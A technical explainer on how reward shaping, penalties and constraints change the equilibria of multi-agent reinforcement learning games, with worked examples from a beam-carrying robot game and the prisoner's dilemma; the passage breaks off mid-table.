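# How reward changes and constraints alter the equilibria of multi-agent learning, and how to check

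## Markov games, equilibria and two ways to add a requirement

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, multiple programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent receives a numerical reward after it acts and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Traffic routing and wireless communication are common applications. An agent's reward depends on what the others do, so there is usually no behaviour that is best for it whatever the others choose. Researchers therefore describe stable outcomes as equilibria, which are combinations of behaviour from which no agent gains by changing only its own.

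People who build these systems usually want more than high reward, such as cars that do not collide or a fair split of the work. A designer can add such a requirement by changing the rewards or by ruling out some behaviour. Either step creates a modified game, which may have different equilibria. A stable outcome may stop being stable, another may take its place, and in some cases no equilibrium remains.

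### States, policies and values

The standard model is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game. Lloyd Shapley defined it in 1953 for two players with opposed interests and proved that it has a stationary equilibrium, one in which behaviour depends only on the current state (Solan and Vieille, 2015, *Stochastic games*). Littman's *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994) brought the model into machine learning, where the usual theory allowed only one adaptive agent and treated any others as fixed parts of the environment.

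A Markov game has a set of states and a set of actions for each agent. At each step, all agents observe the state s and act at the same time. The state and their joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ) determine each agent i's reward rᵢ(s, a) and the probability P(s′ | s, a) of each possible next state s′. With a single agent, this is a Markov decision process, the model used in ordinary reinforcement learning.

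A policy πᵢ(aᵢ | s) gives the probability that agent i takes action aᵢ in state s. The joint policy π collects everyone's policies, and π₋ᵢ stands for the policies of all agents except i. Each agent draws its action independently of the others. The value of a joint policy to agent i is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards counting for less:

Vᵢ(π) = E[ rᵢ(s₀, a₀) + γ rᵢ(s₁, a₁) + γ² rᵢ(s₂, a₂) + … ], where 0 ≤ γ < 1.

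If play stops after a fixed number of steps, γ can be 1.

A very small game is enough to show most of what follows. It comes from Alatur, He and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*. There is one state and one step, and both agents receive the same reward:

| | Agent 2 plays action 1 | Agent 2 plays action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays action 1 | 3 | 2 |
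| Agent 1 plays action 2 | 2 | 4 |

One can picture two robots carrying a beam, with action 1 as "slow" and action 2 as "fast". Matching speeds pay better than mismatched ones, and two fast robots do best. Let p be the probability that agent 1 plays action 2, and q the same probability for agent 2. The expected reward is

V(p, q) = 3(1 − p)(1 − q) + 2(1 − p)q + 2p(1 − q) + 4pq = 3 − p − q + 3pq.

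### Best responses and equilibria

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) shows that if every agent but one keeps its policy fixed, the remaining agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process. An optimal policy for that process is a best response to the other agents' policies. In symbols, πᵢ is a best response to π₋ᵢ if it maximises Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ).

A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy π\* in which every agent is already playing a best response:

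Vᵢ(π\*) ≥ Vᵢ(πᵢ, π\*₋ᵢ) for every agent i and every policy πᵢ.

The deviation gain measures how far a joint policy is from this condition. Agent i's deviation gain is the value of its best response to π₋ᵢ minus its value under the current joint policy. At a Nash equilibrium, every agent's deviation gain is zero. If no agent's gain exceeds a small number ε, the joint policy is an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium, which is the most a learning run can be expected to reach in practice.

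In the example game, the reward rearranges to V = 3 − q + p(3q − 1), so everything agent 1 can influence sits in the factor 3q − 1. If q is above 1/3, agent 1 does best with p = 1. If q is below 1/3, it does best with p = 0. At exactly q = 1/3 its choice makes no difference. The same holds for agent 2 with p and q exchanged. Now match the two sides:

- If q > 1/3, then p = 1, and agent 2's best response to p = 1 is q = 1. This gives (1, 1), worth 4.
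- If q < 1/3, then p = 0, and agent 2's best response is q = 0. This gives (0, 0), worth 3.
- If q = 1/3, agent 2 is randomising, which is a best response only if it too is indifferent, so p = 1/3. This gives (1/3, 1/3), worth 8/3.

There are no other equilibria. An example of an approximate equilibrium is (0.1, 0.1). The reward there is 2.83, and an agent can raise it to 2.90 by never playing action 2, so the deviation gain is 0.07.

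Correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, relaxes the assumption that agents randomise separately. A shared random signal picks a joint action from a distribution σ, and each agent learns only its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no agent gains by replacing its recommended action aᵢ with some other action φᵢ(aᵢ):

E[ rᵢ(φᵢ(aᵢ), a₋ᵢ) ] ≤ E[ rᵢ(a) ] for every agent i and every replacement rule φᵢ.

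In a game with many states, the rule may also depend on the state, and values replace one-step rewards. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, but some correlated equilibria are not Nash equilibria. Suppose the robots toss one shared coin, and both go slow on heads and fast on tails. Neither gains by disobeying, and the expected reward is 3.5. If each robot tosses its own coin instead, the expected reward is only 2.75, because their speeds differ half the time.

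### Why there are usually several equilibria

A single learner in a fixed environment may have several optimal policies, but they all have the same value. With more agents, each agent's best choice depends on the others' choices, and there can be more than one equilibrium, a set of choices in which no agent gains by changing only its own. For example, the best response may be to match a partner's choice of "slow" or "fast". The equilibrium at (1/3, 1/3) is also to be expected. *Existence of Multilateral Nash equilibria for families of games* (2026) recalls Robert Wilson's 1971 theorem that, apart from exceptional cases, a finite game has an odd number of Nash equilibria, so a game with two equilibria in which nobody randomises usually has at least one more. The paper also credits John Harsanyi with the proof that the number is normally finite.

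Adding states can multiply the number of equilibria. Suppose the robots pass through ten rooms in a fixed order and play the example game once in each. Any choice of one of the game's three equilibria per room is an equilibrium of the full ten-room game, so there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, even among policies that look only at the current room. Some games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, have exactly one equilibrium, but a designer should expect several until shown otherwise.

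Equilibria can also differ greatly in quality. Garrido-Merchán works through the "battle of the sexes", in which two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. Its equilibria give the pair payoffs of (2, 1), (1, 2) and (2/3, 2/3). A report that training "converged to a Nash equilibrium" could describe any of the three. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that the main risk in many deployed systems is settling into a bad equilibrium, rather than failing to find one.

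### Requirements that are not rewards

A non-reward requirement is a condition that the joint policy must meet regardless of how much reward it earns. The usual way to write one is to define a cost function c(s, a), add up the expected cost C(π) the same way as reward, and require that C(π) not exceed a threshold α.

Collision avoidance fits this form. If the cost is 1 at every step in which two cars collide and 0 otherwise, the expected total cost is the expected number of collisions per trip. Alatur and colleagues point out that such a cost depends on every agent's actions, since a car's own move doesn't determine whether it will crash at an intersection.

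For a resource cap, the cost is the amount that all agents together draw from a shared supply, and the threshold is the budget. Trivedi and colleagues describe how, without a cap, competing reservation agents can make phantom bookings for their users, restaurants can respond by overbooking, and tables can stand empty in fully booked restaurants. Recent work on teams of agents often uses the same simple form. In *SafeDiSTL* (2026), the agents share one reward and one non-negative cost, with a fixed cost budget for each episode.

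To keep workloads fair, a designer can limit the gap between two agents' expected workloads. If w₁ and w₂ are the amounts of work they do, a limit of d becomes two constraints, E[w₁ − w₂] ≤ d and E[w₂ − w₁] ≤ d. A designer could instead set a minimum expected return for the worst-off agent, which is a different requirement. Both concern averages, so a schedule that flips a fair coin each day to decide which agent does all the work has no gap in expected workload. Similarly, a safety threshold of 0.01 collisions per trip allows an average of one collision every hundred trips. When the cost is non-negative, only a threshold of zero rules out collisions entirely.

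In the example game, the cost is 1 when both agents play action 2 and 0 otherwise, because two fast robots carry the beam quickly but are more likely to hit something. The expected cost is pq, the probability that both go fast. It equals 0 at (0, 0), 1/9 at (1/3, 1/3) and 1 at (1, 1), so any threshold below 1 rules out the equilibrium with the highest reward.

### Changing the rewards or restricting the policies

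Changing the reward leaves every policy available but alters what the agents optimise. The simplest version subtracts a penalty, so agent i learns from rᵢ − λc, where λ is the penalty weight. Other versions give each agent a share of the others' rewards or subtract a measure of how much its return varies. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) uses a traffic version in which each vehicle minimises its own travel time plus β times a term for its effect on the rest of the traffic. In one of the paper's examples, raising β from 0 to 0.3 did not change the equilibrium. A small weight may have no effect because a vehicle switches route only when the weighted social term outweighs the difference in its own travel time.

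The constraint approach keeps the rewards unchanged and restricts the policies. A joint policy is feasible if C(π) ≤ α. Each agent still maximises its original value, but it may switch only to policies that keep the joint policy feasible when the other agents' policies are fixed. A feasible joint policy is a constrained equilibrium, or generalised Nash equilibrium, if no agent can gain from such a switch. Each agent's options therefore depend on what the others do. In the example with a threshold of 1/2, agent 1 may choose any p if q is at most 1/2, but only p up to 1/2 if q = 1.

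The designer also has to choose a different number for each route, a threshold for a constraint or a weight for a penalty. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, which covers deep learning in general rather than games, argue that a threshold expresses the requirement in its own units, while a penalty weight only sets how the requirement is traded off against performance. In their example, a neural network had to have at least half its parameters set to zero, and finding a suitable weight took seven full training runs. They accept penalties for preferences that can be traded off, but object to them for requirements that are not negotiable. Penalty weights need further care in games, because a weight that produces acceptable behaviour in one equilibrium may produce unacceptable behaviour in another equilibrium of the same modified game.

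How the requirement is added also affects whether an equilibrium is guaranteed to exist. Arlington Fink and Masayuki Takahashi separately proved in 1964 that every finite Markov game with discounted rewards has at least one stationary Nash equilibrium. Subtracting λc(s, a) from the rewards gives another game of this kind, so the theorem still applies. It does not cover variance terms or constraints, so existence must be proved separately in those cases.

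### Allowed, in equilibrium, reached by learning

The policies that a game allows, the equilibria among them, and the equilibria that a learning algorithm finds are different things. In the original example game, the allowed policies fill the whole square of pairs (p, q), and three of those points are equilibria. If both agents move their probabilities steadily in the direction that raises the reward, p changes at rate 3q − 1 and q at rate 3p − 1, so p + q changes at rate 3(p + q) − 2. Starting points with p + q above 2/3 lead to the better equilibrium, (1, 1), and those below lead to the worse one, (0, 0). Only starting points exactly on the dividing line lead to (1/3, 1/3). If the starting point is drawn uniformly from the square, the agents reach the better equilibrium with probability 7/9 and the worse one with probability 2/9.

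*Survival of the strictest* (Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos, 2021) proves that, for a large family of learning rules in repeated matrix games, an equilibrium reliably attracts the learning process if and only if it is strict, meaning that any agent that deviates does strictly worse. Both pure equilibria of the example are strict, but the mixed equilibrium (1/3, 1/3) is not, so these rules do not reliably converge to it. For Markov games, *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria* (2022) gives convergence guarantees near suitably stable equilibria. Such guarantees apply only to runs that start close enough to the equilibrium.

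Where learning starts affects which equilibrium the agents reach. In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) ran ordinary policy gradient on the Stag Hunt, a game with a rewarding cooperative equilibrium and a safer, poorer one. It reached cooperation from 27.0% of the 441 starting points in a grid. A learning rule that also accounted for how each agent's policy shapes the other's future learning raised this to 42.6%. Both used the same rewards, so the difference came from the learning rule.

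Learning may also fail to reach an equilibrium. *Agentic Markets* (2025) shows that gradient-based learners can fail to converge even to a game's only strict equilibrium from some starting points. Even if learning does reach an equilibrium, it may not meet a requirement that the designer left out of the game. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a learner that chooses the equilibrium with the highest total value across agents. High values for some agents can make up for low values for others, so individual targets need a separate check, because the chosen equilibrium may miss some that another equilibrium would have met.

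### Kept, lost and new equilibria

Comparing the original and modified games means comparing their sets of equilibrium joint policies. An equilibrium is kept if it belongs to both sets, lost if it belongs only to the original game's set, and new if it belongs only to the modified game's.

Paying each agent an extra 0.5 whenever it plays action 1 produces all three outcomes in the example game. The factor that decides agent 1's best response falls from 3q − 1 to 3q − 1.5, and agent 2's changes in the same way. The modified game has equilibria at (0, 0), (1/2, 1/2) and (1, 1), so the two pure equilibria are kept, (1/3, 1/3) is lost and (1/2, 1/2) is new. Larger bonuses can remove every original equilibrium. If agent 1 receives 3 extra for action 1 and agent 2 receives 3 extra for action 2, each has a best action whatever the other does, and the only equilibrium is (0, 1). It yields 2 under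 the original reward, less than any of the original three.

The labels compare only policies, so agents can earn different rewards at a kept equilibrium after the change. The labels also require an exact match. If a change moves the mixed equilibrium from 1/3 to 0.34, one equilibrium counts as lost and another as new, even though the policies have barely changed. The deviation gain in the original game distinguishes a small shift like this from a larger one. It is about 0.013 at (0.34, 0.34), whereas agent 1 could gain 2 by deviating at (0, 1).

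An equilibrium that survives a reward change may still become harder to reach. The bonus of 0.5 preserves both pure equilibria, but it shifts the boundary between the starting points that lead to each one. The boundary moves from p + q = 2/3 to p + q = 1, so the probability of ending at (1, 1) from a random start drops from 7/9 to 1/2.

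## Reward changes that leave the equilibria unchanged

Designers often add rewards only to speed up learning. If two robots receive no reward until they deliver a beam, they can take a long time to learn which earlier moves helped. Rewards for progress give quicker feedback, but they can also reinforce the wrong behaviour. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a program learning to ride a bicycle to a goal received a bonus for progress. The program learned to ride in circles and collect the bonus repeatedly.

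Potential-based shaping avoids this problem. The designer chooses a function Φᵢ, the potential, which assigns a number to each state, usually a higher one to states that look more promising. Whenever play moves from state s to state s′, agent i receives the extra reward

Fᵢ(s, s′) = γΦᵢ(s′) − Φᵢ(s).

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential-based reward shaping leaves a single agent's optimal policies unchanged. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the result to games, showing that the shaping leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged. Each agent can have its own potential, and some can have none.

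### Why the extra rewards cancel

Take any sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … that play might produce. With the usual discounting, agent i's extra rewards add up to

[γΦᵢ(s₁) − Φᵢ(s₀)] + γ[γΦᵢ(s₂) − Φᵢ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦᵢ(s₃) − Φᵢ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes +γΦᵢ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦᵢ(s₁), so these cancel. The second also contributes +γ²Φᵢ(s₂), which the third cancels, and so on. After T steps only two terms remain:

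γᵀΦᵢ(s_T) − Φᵢ(s₀).

If the potential is bounded and γ is below 1, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows. The extra rewards then total −Φᵢ(s₀), whatever the agents did along the way. This is true of every possible sequence, so it is also true on average when the agents or the environment behave randomly:

V′ᵢ(π) = Vᵢ(π) − Φᵢ(s₀) for every joint policy π,

where V′ᵢ is the value in the modified game. Agent i's policy cannot affect the starting state, so the shift is the same for all of its policies. It drops out when we compare two of them:

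V′ᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − V′ᵢ(π) = Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π).

Every deviation gain is therefore unchanged. The two games have the same Nash equilibria and, for any ε, the same ε-approximate equilibria. Correlated equilibria are also the same, because the extra rewards still cancel when a shared signal coordinates the agents.

This kind of shaping leaves the equilibria unchanged at any weight, because multiplying Φᵢ by 100 just gives another potential. A penalty, however, can change the equilibria once its weight is large enough.

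### A bonus that does not cancel

A three-state game shows what goes wrong with an ordinary progress bonus. Two robots carry a beam from a dock, through a halfway point, to a goal. The beam always moves from the dock to the halfway point, where each robot chooses to push or pull. If both push, the beam reaches the goal, each robot receives a reward of 4, and the episode ends. If either pulls, the beam returns to the dock. The discount factor is 0.9.

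The original game has two equilibria among policies that depend only on the current state. If both robots push, each earns 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and pulling would only delay or prevent the delivery. If both always pull, each earns 0, and neither gains by switching because it can't deliver the beam alone.

Suppose the designer gives each robot a reward of 1 whenever the beam moves from the dock to the halfway point. If both push, each robot earns 1 + 3.6 = 4.6. But if one robot always pulls while the other pushes, the beam moves back and forth and the robot that pulls collects the bonus on every second step, which is worth 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 5.26. Its deviation gain is 0.66, so both pushing, which delivers the beam, is no longer an equilibrium. Both pulling is still an equilibrium, and there are new equilibria in which one robot always pulls and the other sometimes or always pushes. The beam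 never arrives in any equilibrium of the modified game.

The designer can give the same bonus safely by setting the potential to 1/0.9, or about 1.11, at the halfway point and 0 elsewhere. Reaching the halfway point still adds 0.9 × 1.11 = 1 to the reward, but leaving it in either direction now subtracts 1.11. A round trip therefore adds 1 − 0.9 × 1.11 = 0, and delivering the beam is worth 3.6 again.

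### What "necessary" means

*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2011) proves that if every agent's shaping term is potential-based, the original and modified games have the same Nash equilibria. Devlin and Kudenko published a proof that this condition is sufficient while the paper was under review. The paper also proves that the condition is necessary, in the sense that if a shaping term F(s, s′) is not potential-based, there is some game whose equilibria change when it is added.

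The proof of necessity builds such a game from three states. In state 1, one agent chooses between going directly to state 3 and going there through state 2. Nobody else's actions matter, and play then stays in state 3, where we can assume that the bonus is zero. Let

Δ = F(1, 2) + γF(2, 3) − F(1, 3),

which is how much more the agent collects in bonuses on the detour than on the direct route. For a potential-based term, Δ is always zero. If it is not zero, let the original reward be Δ/2 for the direct route and 0 for the detour. The direct route is then better by Δ/2 before the bonuses and worse by Δ/2 after them. If Δ is negative, the detour is better before and worse after. Either way, the agent's best choice reverses.

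"Necessary" therefore means that no other bonus of this kind is safe in every game, though one may be safe in a particular game. If the progress bonus in the beam game is 0.5 instead of 1, delivering is worth 4.1 and going back and forth is worth 2.63, so both original equilibria remain and no new ones appear. But the designer has to know the rewards and transitions to establish this, and a bonus that is safe in one version of an environment may not be safe in the next.

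### Where the guarantee fails in practice

The cancellation depends on details that are easy to get wrong in code. The shaping term and the learning algorithm must use the same discount factor. If the shaping term uses γ′ and the learner uses γ, then

γ′Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ′ − γ)Φ(s′).

The bracket cancels as before, but the last term is an ordinary reward for reaching states with high potential. In the beam game, suppose the potential is 10 at the halfway point and 0 elsewhere, and the shaping term leaves out the discount (γ′ = 1). The last term then adds a reward of 0.1 × 10 = 1 for each arrival at the halfway point, the same bonus that removed the good equilibrium.

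In *SAT-MARL*, Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2020) used a discount factor of 1 for shaping and 0.95 for the learning algorithms in most of their experiments on a simulated factory. They note that the guarantee requires the two to match, but judged the practical effect of the mismatch negligible in their case. Their system is a poor test of the theorem because its entire reward consisted of differences in potential. If those differences had cancelled exactly, every policy would have received the same total reward and the agents would have had nothing to learn.

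If episodes end, the potential must also be zero in every terminal state. Otherwise the term γᵀΦᵢ(s_T) remains, and its size depends on when and where the agents finish. People often break this rule by adding a flat bonus of 1 per step. In a game that never ends, the bonus is harmless because it adds the same total to every policy. It is a potential-based term with Φ = −10 in every state, since 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1. In the beam game, however, the bonus stops when the robots deliver the beam, so they can get more reward by never finishing.

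The table shows what each robot earns, starting from the dock.

| Reward | Both push | Either always pulls |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.6 | 0 |
| Bonus of 1 for reaching the halfway point | 4.6 | 5.26 |
| The same bonus as a potential-based term | 3.6 | 0 |
| Potential of 10 halfway, with the wrong discount factor | 4.6 | 5.26 |
| Flat bonus of 1 per step | 5.5 | 10 |

Bahrpeyma notes that a potential learned from data may not be zero at the end of an episode, so the designer has to set it to zero there. *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this in a simulated football game, using a potential that comes from a model that scores how well an image of the pitch matches a written instruction.

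Potentials that depend on actions need a correction. With a term of the form γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the agent's next action, the sum reduces to −Φ(s₀, a₀), which depends on the agent's first choice. A learner that compares actions in any state s will undervalue each action a by Φ(s, a). Suppose a designer wants to encourage pushing, and gives pushing at the halfway point a potential of 5 and everything else a potential of 0. If the other robot pushes, a robot at the halfway point values pushing at 4 − 5 = −1, but values pulling once and delivering on the next attempt at 0.81 × 4 = 3.24. The potential therefore discourages pushing. The agent can correct this by adding Φ(s, a) back when it compares actions.

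The early proofs also assumed that the potential stays fixed during learning. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) set out to address this limitation in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*. A changing potential is safe if the term is γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s), where Φₜ is the potential in force at step t, because each value is still added once and subtracted once. Learning algorithms that reuse stored experience can break this pairing. Bahrpeyma warns against recomputing the potential of s′ with the latest potential function while keeping the old value for s.

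### Rescaling, other agents' actions and order-preserving rewards

Like potential-based shaping, multiplying all of an agent's rewards by the same positive number leaves the equilibria unchanged. The agent's deviation gains are multiplied by that number too, so gains that were zero stay zero. Each agent can have a different multiplier. Approximate equilibria do depend on the scale, because doubling an agent's rewards turns a gain of 0.1 into 0.2.

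In a one-shot game, adding a term that depends only on the other agents' actions also leaves the equilibria unchanged. For example, giving agent 1 an extra 100 whenever agent 2 goes fast raises agent 1's reward but doesn't change which of agent 1's actions is better. In games with several steps, such a term can alter the equilibria, because an agent's action now can affect what the others do later. Suppose robot 1 in the beam game receives an extra 1 each time robot 2 pushes. If both push, robot 1 earns 0.9 × (4 + 1) = 4.5. If robot 1 always pulls instead, robot 2 has to keep pushing, and robot 1 earns 4.74.

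For one-shot games, Tewolde and Conitzer, in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best-Response Sets*, proved that these two changes are the only ones of their type that are always safe. They considered rules that replace each payoff in the table using only that payoff and its position. Such a rule preserves the Nash equilibria of every game if and only if it has the form

u′ᵢ(a) = αᵢuᵢ(a) + cᵢ(a₋ᵢ), with αᵢ > 0,

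where uᵢ is agent i's payoff and cᵢ can be any function of the others' actions. Potential-based shaping fits the same pattern if one treats whole policies as the actions: it multiplies every value by 1 and adds a constant.

Cubing the payoffs does not have this form. In the first example game, it turns 2, 3 and 4 into 8, 27 and 64. The order of the payoffs stays the same, so both robots going slow and both going fast are still equilibria. But in the mixed equilibrium, the probability that a robot goes fast depends on the sizes of the differences between payoffs, and it falls from 1/3 to 19/75, or about 0.25.

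Rules that depend on the whole payoff table can preserve equilibria in other ways. If an action is strictly worse than some alternative whatever the others do, no equilibrium uses it, so a designer can lower its payoffs by any amount without changing the equilibria. No fast test can identify all such cases unless a widely held assumption in computer science is wrong. Tewolde and Conitzer cite a 2008 proof by Ye Du that deciding whether two two-player games have the same Nash equilibria is co-NP-hard. Checking whether one table is a rescaled and shifted version of another is easier, because it only requires solving a set of linear equations and inequalities.

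*ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) replaces each agent's reward with a learned one and uses a different condition, based only on order. Abboud and Gal prove that the Nash equilibria stay the same if the old and new rewards rank every possible course of play in the same order. The proof assumes that the environment has no randomness and that the other agents' fixed policies are deterministic, so each sequence of actions by the remaining agent leads to a single outcome.

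Both assumptions matter. An agent that can choose between a certain reward of 3 and an even chance of 0 or 5 should take the 3, because the gamble is worth 2.5 on average. After cubing, the choice is between 27 and an average of 62.5, so the gamble is better even though cubing keeps the outcomes in the same order. Other agents' randomness has a similar effect, which is why cubing moved the mixed equilibrium in the example above. The result therefore holds for equilibria in which no agent randomises, but not for the full set of Nash equilibria.

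ARMS only approximates the condition. It trains a neural network to rank pairs of 16-step segments in the same order as the original reward. Abboud and Gal tested it on agents that repeatedly travel to assigned goals on a grid with obstacles. The original reward arrived only every 20 steps, so some segments contained no reward. With 16 independently learning agents, the cumulative original reward at the end of training was about 1,213 without shaping, 1,307 with a distance-based potential and 2,156 with ARMS.

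Those rewards overstate how well the agents did the task. At the exploration setting behind these figures, the 16 ARMS agents together reached about one goal every 500 steps. Abboud and Gal explain that agents could collect a small reward half the time by stepping back and forth. With more exploration, the rate rose to about one goal every 32 steps. In tests on 50 new maps at this higher setting, 32 agents had 4.27 collisions per step with ARMS, compared with 6.62 with the distance-based potential and 7.77 without shaping. These improvements in behaviour are useful, but the experiments did not test whether the equilibria had changed.

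### Small changes

Many reward changes fit none of these safe forms but are small. Suppose that no agent's reward changes by more than ε at any step. The total change in the value of any joint policy is then at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ). Let π\* be an equilibrium of the modified game, and let agent i consider switching to πᵢ. Then

Vᵢ(πᵢ, π\*₋ᵢ) ≤ V′ᵢ(πᵢ, π\*₋ᵢ) + ε/(1 − γ)
≤ V′ᵢ(π\*) + ε/(1 − γ)
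≤ Vᵢ(π\*) + 2ε/(1 − γ).

The first and third steps use the bound on how much values can change, and the second uses π\* being an equilibrium of the modified game. No agent can gain more than 2ε/(1 − γ) by deviating from π\* in the original game, so π\* is a 2ε/(1 − γ)-approximate equilibrium there. The same argument with the two games swapped shows that every equilibrium of the original game is an approximate equilibrium of the modified game.

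The bound is weak when γ is close to 1. With γ = 0.99, a change of 0.01 per step allows an agent to gain up to 2 by deviating. The actual gain can be much smaller. In the first example game, where play lasts one step, the bonus of 0.5 for going slow created a new equilibrium at (1/2, 1/2). The bound allows a gain of 1 there, but an agent in the original game could gain only 0.25 by deviating from that point.

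Any potential-based part of a change can be left out when measuring ε, because it does not affect deviation gains. This gives a bound for the case where the shaping term uses a discount factor of 1 and the learner uses γ. The remaining reward change is at most (1 − γ)M per step, where M is the largest absolute value of the potential. The bound is then 2M, however close γ is to 1.

Some equilibria remain exact equilibria after small reward changes. Suppose that the agents' policies are deterministic and that, in every state, an agent loses at least δ if it takes any other action once and then returns to its policy. Changing each reward by at most ε can raise the value of deviating by at most ε/(1 − γ) and lower the value of staying by the same amount, so the agent still loses by deviating once if 2ε/(1 − γ) is less than δ. It also gains nothing from longer deviations, because with the others'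 policies fixed it faces an ordinary Markov decision process, in which a policy that no single-step change can improve is optimal. In the first example game, a robot that deviates loses 2 when both go fast and 1 when both go slow, so the fast equilibrium remains an equilibrium under any change below 1, and the slow one under any change below 1/2.

A weak equilibrium, in which some agent could deviate without losing reward, has no such margin. When both robots in the beam game always pull, either one would earn the same by pushing. Adding a reward of 0.01 for each push removes this equilibrium and leaves only the one in which they deliver the beam. The designer would welcome that change, but a reward of 0.01 for pulling could just as easily remove a weak equilibrium that the designer wanted. The mixed equilibrium of the first example game is also weak, but a small bonus shifts it slightly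 instead of removing it.

### The same equilibria, a different outcome

A reward change that leaves every equilibrium in place can still affect which one the agents learn. Devlin and Kudenko explain this for Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated values for each action in each state and updates it from experience. Adding a potential-based term has the same effect on behaviour as adding Φ(s) to every initial entry for state s, provided the agent chooses actions by comparing their estimated values. Bahrpeyma cautions that this equivalence does not automatically extend to neural networks. For a single agent, a different starting table mainly affects how long learning takes. With several learners, it also changes what each one experiences while the others are still adapting, so the group may settle on a different equilibrium.

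The experiment used a game with a risky option and a safe one. Agent 1 first chooses which option both agents will face. The safe option always gives a reward of 9. The risky option gives 10 if the agents then choose matching actions and −10 if they don't. The game's three equilibria are the safe option and the two ways of matching. Each version of the experiment had 100 runs.

| Shaping | Result after training |
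|---|---|
| None | The agents coordinated for 10 about 72% of the time |
| Potential that favours matching | They coordinated for 10 about 100% of the time |
| Potential that favours mismatching | They settled on the safe option for 9 |
| Bonus for mismatching that is not potential-based | They mismatched, which is not an equilibrium of the original game |

Neither potential changed the equilibria, but one led the agents to the best outcome and the other led them away from it. With the misleading potential, the agents settled after about 10,000 episodes, compared with 29,000 without shaping, so fast convergence did not indicate a good result. In the last version, the agents received 10 for taking the risky option and another 30 for mismatching. Including the original −10, the total reward for mismatching was 30, more than the 20 for matching or the 9 for playing safe.

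Lu and colleagues suggest using an estimate of each state's value at equilibrium as the potential, because the immediate shaped reward then shows how good an action is. If a game has several equilibria, each has its own state values, so the designer must choose which equilibrium to estimate, and that choice can influence which policies the agents end up learning.

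## Penalties and shared rewards: how the weight moves the equilibria

A collision penalty or a share of a partner's reward changes an agent's return by an amount that depends on the joint policy, unlike potential-based shaping. It therefore makes some deviations more attractive and others less, by an amount that depends on its weight.

Suppose agent i learns from rᵢ + wfᵢ, where fᵢ is the added term and w is its weight. For a penalty, fᵢ = −c and w is the penalty weight λ. Take one particular deviation, with the other agents' policies fixed. If it gains agent i an amount G of the original reward and loses it an amount L of the added term, the net gain is

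G − wL.

Neither G nor L depends on w. If both are positive, the deviation benefits the deviating agent at weights below G/L but not above it, so G/L is the critical weight for that deviation. If both are negative, the deviation benefits the agent only at weights above G/L.

A joint policy is an equilibrium if no agent can gain by deviating. Each deviation can rule out only the weights on one side of its critical weight, so the weights at which a joint policy is an equilibrium form a single interval, which may be empty. Once the weight passes the upper end of this interval, the joint policy stops being an equilibrium, and increasing the weight further cannot make it an equilibrium again.

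In the first example game, two robots earn 4 each if both go fast, 3 each if both go slow and 2 each if their speeds differ. Suppose the designer subtracts λ from each robot's reward when both go fast. Each robot then gets 4 − λ if both stay fast, but 2 if it alone slows down, so the critical weight is 2. At λ = 1.9, both going fast is still an equilibrium, with the same collision risk as before. At λ = 2.1, the only equilibrium is for both to go slow.

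Training results can hide this jump. If the robots follow the reward gradient from a random starting point, they both end up going fast with probability 7/9 with no penalty, 1/2 at λ = 1 and 2/9 at λ = 1.5. A designer who averages collisions over many runs would see a smooth decline as λ increases, even though each run that ends with both robots going fast still has the full collision risk.

The mixed equilibrium moves gradually, but in an unhelpful direction. Each robot goes fast with probability 1/(3 − λ), which rises from 1/3 to 1 as λ goes from 0 to 2. The penalty makes going fast less rewarding, so a robot will randomise only if its partner goes fast more often.

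### Sharing rewards in the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two agents chooses to cooperate or defect. Two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one agent defects, it earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. Each agent earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although they would both earn more if they both cooperated.

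Now let each agent also receive w times the other's reward. An agent's modified reward is:

| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 + 3w | 5w |
| Defect | 5 | 1 + w |

Against a defector, cooperating is better if 5w > 1 + w, or w > 1/4, since the agent gives up 1 of its own reward to raise the other's from 1 to 5. Against a cooperator, cooperating is better if 3 + 3w > 5, or w > 2/3, since the agent gives up 2 to raise the other's reward from 0 to 3. These two boundaries divide the weights into three ranges.

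| Weight | Pure equilibria | Original rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | Both defect | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| Between 1/4 and 2/3 | One cooperates and the other defects | 0 and 5 | 5 |
| Above 2/3 | Both cooperate | 3 and 3 | 6 |

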